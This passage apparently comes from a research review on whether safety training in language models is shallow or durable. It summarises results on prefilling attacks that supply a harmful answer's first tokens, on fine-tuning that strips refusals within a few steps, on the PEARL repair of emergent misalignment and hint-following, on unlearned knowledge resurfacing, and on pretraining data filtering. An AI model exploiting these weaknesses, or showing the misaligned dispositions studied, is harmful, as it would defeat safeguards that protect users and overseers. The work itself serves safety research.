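An earlier study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), suggests why fine-tuning can suppress a behavior without removing much of what produces it. It found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The study compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their pre-trained versions gave to each token of harmful answers. These probabilities were very different for the first few tokens but much more similar for the rest.

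A harmful answer has an opening and a continuation, so its probability is

*P*(harmful answer) = *P*(opening) × *P*(continuation, given the opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.81. If training lowers only the first factor, to 0.01, the product falls to 0.009 and the model looks safe. But the second factor is still 0.9, so anyone who can supply the opening will usually get the rest.

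The experiments are consistent with this. The pre-trained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version almost never gave a harmful answer on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied forty.

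Fine-tuning can quickly raise the first factor again. When Qi and colleagues trained the safe version on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries also raised the rate, to 23.4%.

Qi and colleagues also tried to lower the second factor. They wrote 256 training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. After the model was trained on these, attacks that supplied forty harmful tokens succeeded only 4.5% of the time. The model also kept more of its safety training under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo it.

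A different protection, penalizing changes to the first five tokens during training, worked against harmful fine-tuning. The rate ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. But whoever trains the model has to apply the penalty. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can require it, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

These experiments used old models with about 7 billion weights. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow safety training as a known property of current models, though it relies on Qi and colleagues for that claim.

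### Practice at recovering

He and colleagues built on this idea. Once a model is partly repaired, nearly all the answers it writes are good from the first word, so further reinforcement learning gives it almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. Their method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), supplies the bad starts:

1. Collect 50 answers to each training question from the faulty model, and keep the bad ones.
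2. Give the model under repair each question several times, once with a blank answer and twice with the opening of a bad answer already in place, cut off at a random point.
3. Have it write several continuations from each starting point, and score only the part it wrote.
4. Reinforce the continuations that score above the average for their starting point.

The last step uses the formula

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

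where *r* is a continuation's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point. Suppose that six of eight continuations from a bad opening stay bad and score −0.8, while two recover and score 0.6. Then *μ* is −0.45 and *σ* is about 0.61, so *A* is about 1.7 for the two recoveries and −0.6 for the rest. Training makes the recoveries more probable even though a score of 0.6 would be below average for answers that started well.

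For the insecure-code model, a short round of ordinary fine-tuning followed by PEARL lowered misalignment to 1.02%. After 18,000 bad examples, misalignment was still only 1.67%, compared with 14.82% for ordinary fine-tuning alone. GPT-4o-mini both scored the answers during training and judged them in the tests, so the repaired model might have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores well. But when three other AI models judged the PEARL model, its misalignment was also no more than about 1.4%.

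The bad openings add to this durability, but most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same bad openings, each followed by a good answer, ended at 12.5%. Reinforcement learning without the openings, using as many sampled answers as PEARL and no initial fine-tuning, ended at 1.5%. The comparable version of PEARL ended at 0.12%.

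PEARL did less well against hint-following. In GPT-OSS it slowed the relapse, but hint-following still rose from 2.0% to 21.8% after 2,000 bad examples. In Qwen3-4B, PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning both had rates of about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but ordinary fine-tuning had a much lower rate after 2,000. He and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning did well there because its examples targeted the hints directly. Training on math and programming also raised the PEARL models' hint-following, from 2.0% to 4.1% in GPT-OSS and from 1.6% to 4.0% in Qwen. After the same training, the Qwen model with ordinary fine-tuning had a slightly higher rate, 4.5%, but its rate rose less.

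Another method would have looked better than PEARL if the researchers hadn't also measured accuracy. They trained Qwen to make the hint-following answers less probable, the reverse of normal training. The measured fault fell to 0.6%, lower than with PEARL, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 48.1% with PEARL and 42.9% for the original model.

### What a relapse proves

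Training a repaired model on the original bad examples restores the upstream cause of the fault, so a relapse doesn't by itself show that the repair failed. Similarly, a patient who takes antibiotics for an ulcer may get another one after catching the infection again, even if the antibiotics worked. The model's relapse is informative only when compared with how a model that never had the fault responds to the same training.

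He and colleagues made this comparison for the insecure-code model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the bad examples.

| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired with good answers about safety | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
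| Repaired with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The healthy model did worse than the repaired one under the same training, so the repaired model's rise to 14.8% is weak evidence that the old fault survived the repair. The same applies to secure code, which Wang and colleagues used against emergent misalignment.

A hidden fault would most likely appear early in training on bad examples, since reviving it should take less training than learning it from scratch. The early results are mixed. After the first 500 bad examples, one of the three extra judges rated 13.9% of answers from the model repaired in the ordinary way as misaligned, compared with 5.6% for the original model. The other two judges rated the original model worse, and by 2,000 examples all three did.

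The model repaired with PEARL resisted the bad examples far better than the original model did, so PEARL evidently did more than return the model to its original state. Nadaf's test of weight edits also required added resistance of this kind, but he measured it by strengthening the persona directly. PEARL might not pass that version of the test.

Blocking the responsible features may not keep working if the bad data remain in training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes fine-tuning on bad examples with a penalty that kept selected features from driving emergent misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned after more passes with the same penalty. It returned even when the researchers froze all the layers after the blocked one, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the block. The researchers consider it possible that the features'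 meaning shifted during training.

A relapse under unrelated training is stronger evidence that the repair was incomplete. Hint-following rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after training on solutions to math problems, which don't teach a model to trust a professor's wrong answer, so the tendency must largely have been in the weights already. But it may not be the tendency that the researchers planted. The original GPT-OSS followed hints 26.1% of the time, so the repair had pushed the model well below its normal rate, and the later training may have let it return partway to that rate.

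*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a rebound in both directions. Models fine-tuned to be safer quickly returned toward their starting point when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models did the same when trained on harmless ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found little emergent misalignment after most kinds of training on good data, whether or not the data was related to the original bad examples. A rebound would also explain why training on math and programming reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model, which was well behaved before it was trained on insecure code.

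This explanation can't be complete. In one version of Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning had failed to suppress hint-following, which remained at 74.8%. Training on math and programming then reduced it to 5.2%, below the original model's 19.8%. Practice at solving problems probably also taught the model to rely on its own reasoning.

Apparent recoveries need to be interpreted as cautiously as relapses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move the models between misalignment and good behavior.

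### Hidden facts and missing facts

For factual knowledge, researchers have a cleaner way to tell a revival from new learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place. They applied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, to the whole set. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with another, so a model that gets the untaught years right must still have had them in its weights. They measured

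recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

Even unrelated training sometimes brings back what was erased. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in a toy network whose individual weights researchers could follow. Training the network on other material after an erasure moved the weights almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken.

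Deeb and Roger's test would be hard to adapt to a disposition. In emergent misalignment, training on one kind of bad behavior teaches others, so researchers can't hold some bad behaviors out of the retraining and expect them to stay untaught, as they can with dates. They need a healthy model for comparison instead, like the one He and colleagues used.

### Filtering before pre-training

The alternative to suppressing knowledge after training is to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about potentially dangerous biology from the training text, then pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They measured the effect with public test questions that are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

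Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pre-training collection. A milder version used a small trained classifier in the last stage of pre-training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

They compared these models with unfiltered ones treated with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of suppression after training. It trains a small set of added weights so that text on the dangerous subject produces activations at right angles to its original ones, while activations for other text stay nearly the same. Without further training, the two approaches did about equally well, though circuit breaking was somewhat better on multiple-choice questions and filtering was better on a harder format in which the model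 can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder format.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the effect of circuit breaking soon wore off, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject did not change. This is the most informative comparison because that text doesn't teach the dangerous subject. The suppressed models were recovering knowledge they had kept, and filtering had left little to recover.

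The researchers also fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the dangerous subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with suppression added after training. A filtered model is mostly learning the material for the first time rather than recovering it, so its slow progress indicates how a model behaves when it never had the knowledge.

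O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think getting good training text is the greater obstacle. The biology questions and documents they used come from a collection that reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter had no measurable side effects on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But it also removed a lot of harmless science, which the researchers warn could affect a model in ways standard tests miss. Their models were also too weak to compete with others of the same size, so the results can't show what a leading model would lose.

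Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a short scientific summary containing the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such information, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood both harmful fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

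This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, though a person who can find the information that way doesn't need the model to find it. A company that runs its own model could even make use of the weakness by giving trusted researchers a version with access to a specialist library and everyone else the version that lacks the knowledge.

### Why a bad disposition may be harder to filter out

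Filtering seems to work less well against bad behavior than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text before pre-training. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on the harmful text. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about AI helped less than adding good examples.

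O'Brien and colleagues speculate about the reason. A technical fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. For example, the web pages that Vetter and colleagues matched to sarcasm and jailbreaks covered nearly every topic, so filtering them out would remove an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

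Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may also need to have seen bad behavior to turn away from it. The refusals that Qi and colleagues placed partway through harmful answers and the bad openings in PEARL both give a model practice at turning away. There is no equivalent practice for dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false information about the filtered subject, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on that subject often went up.
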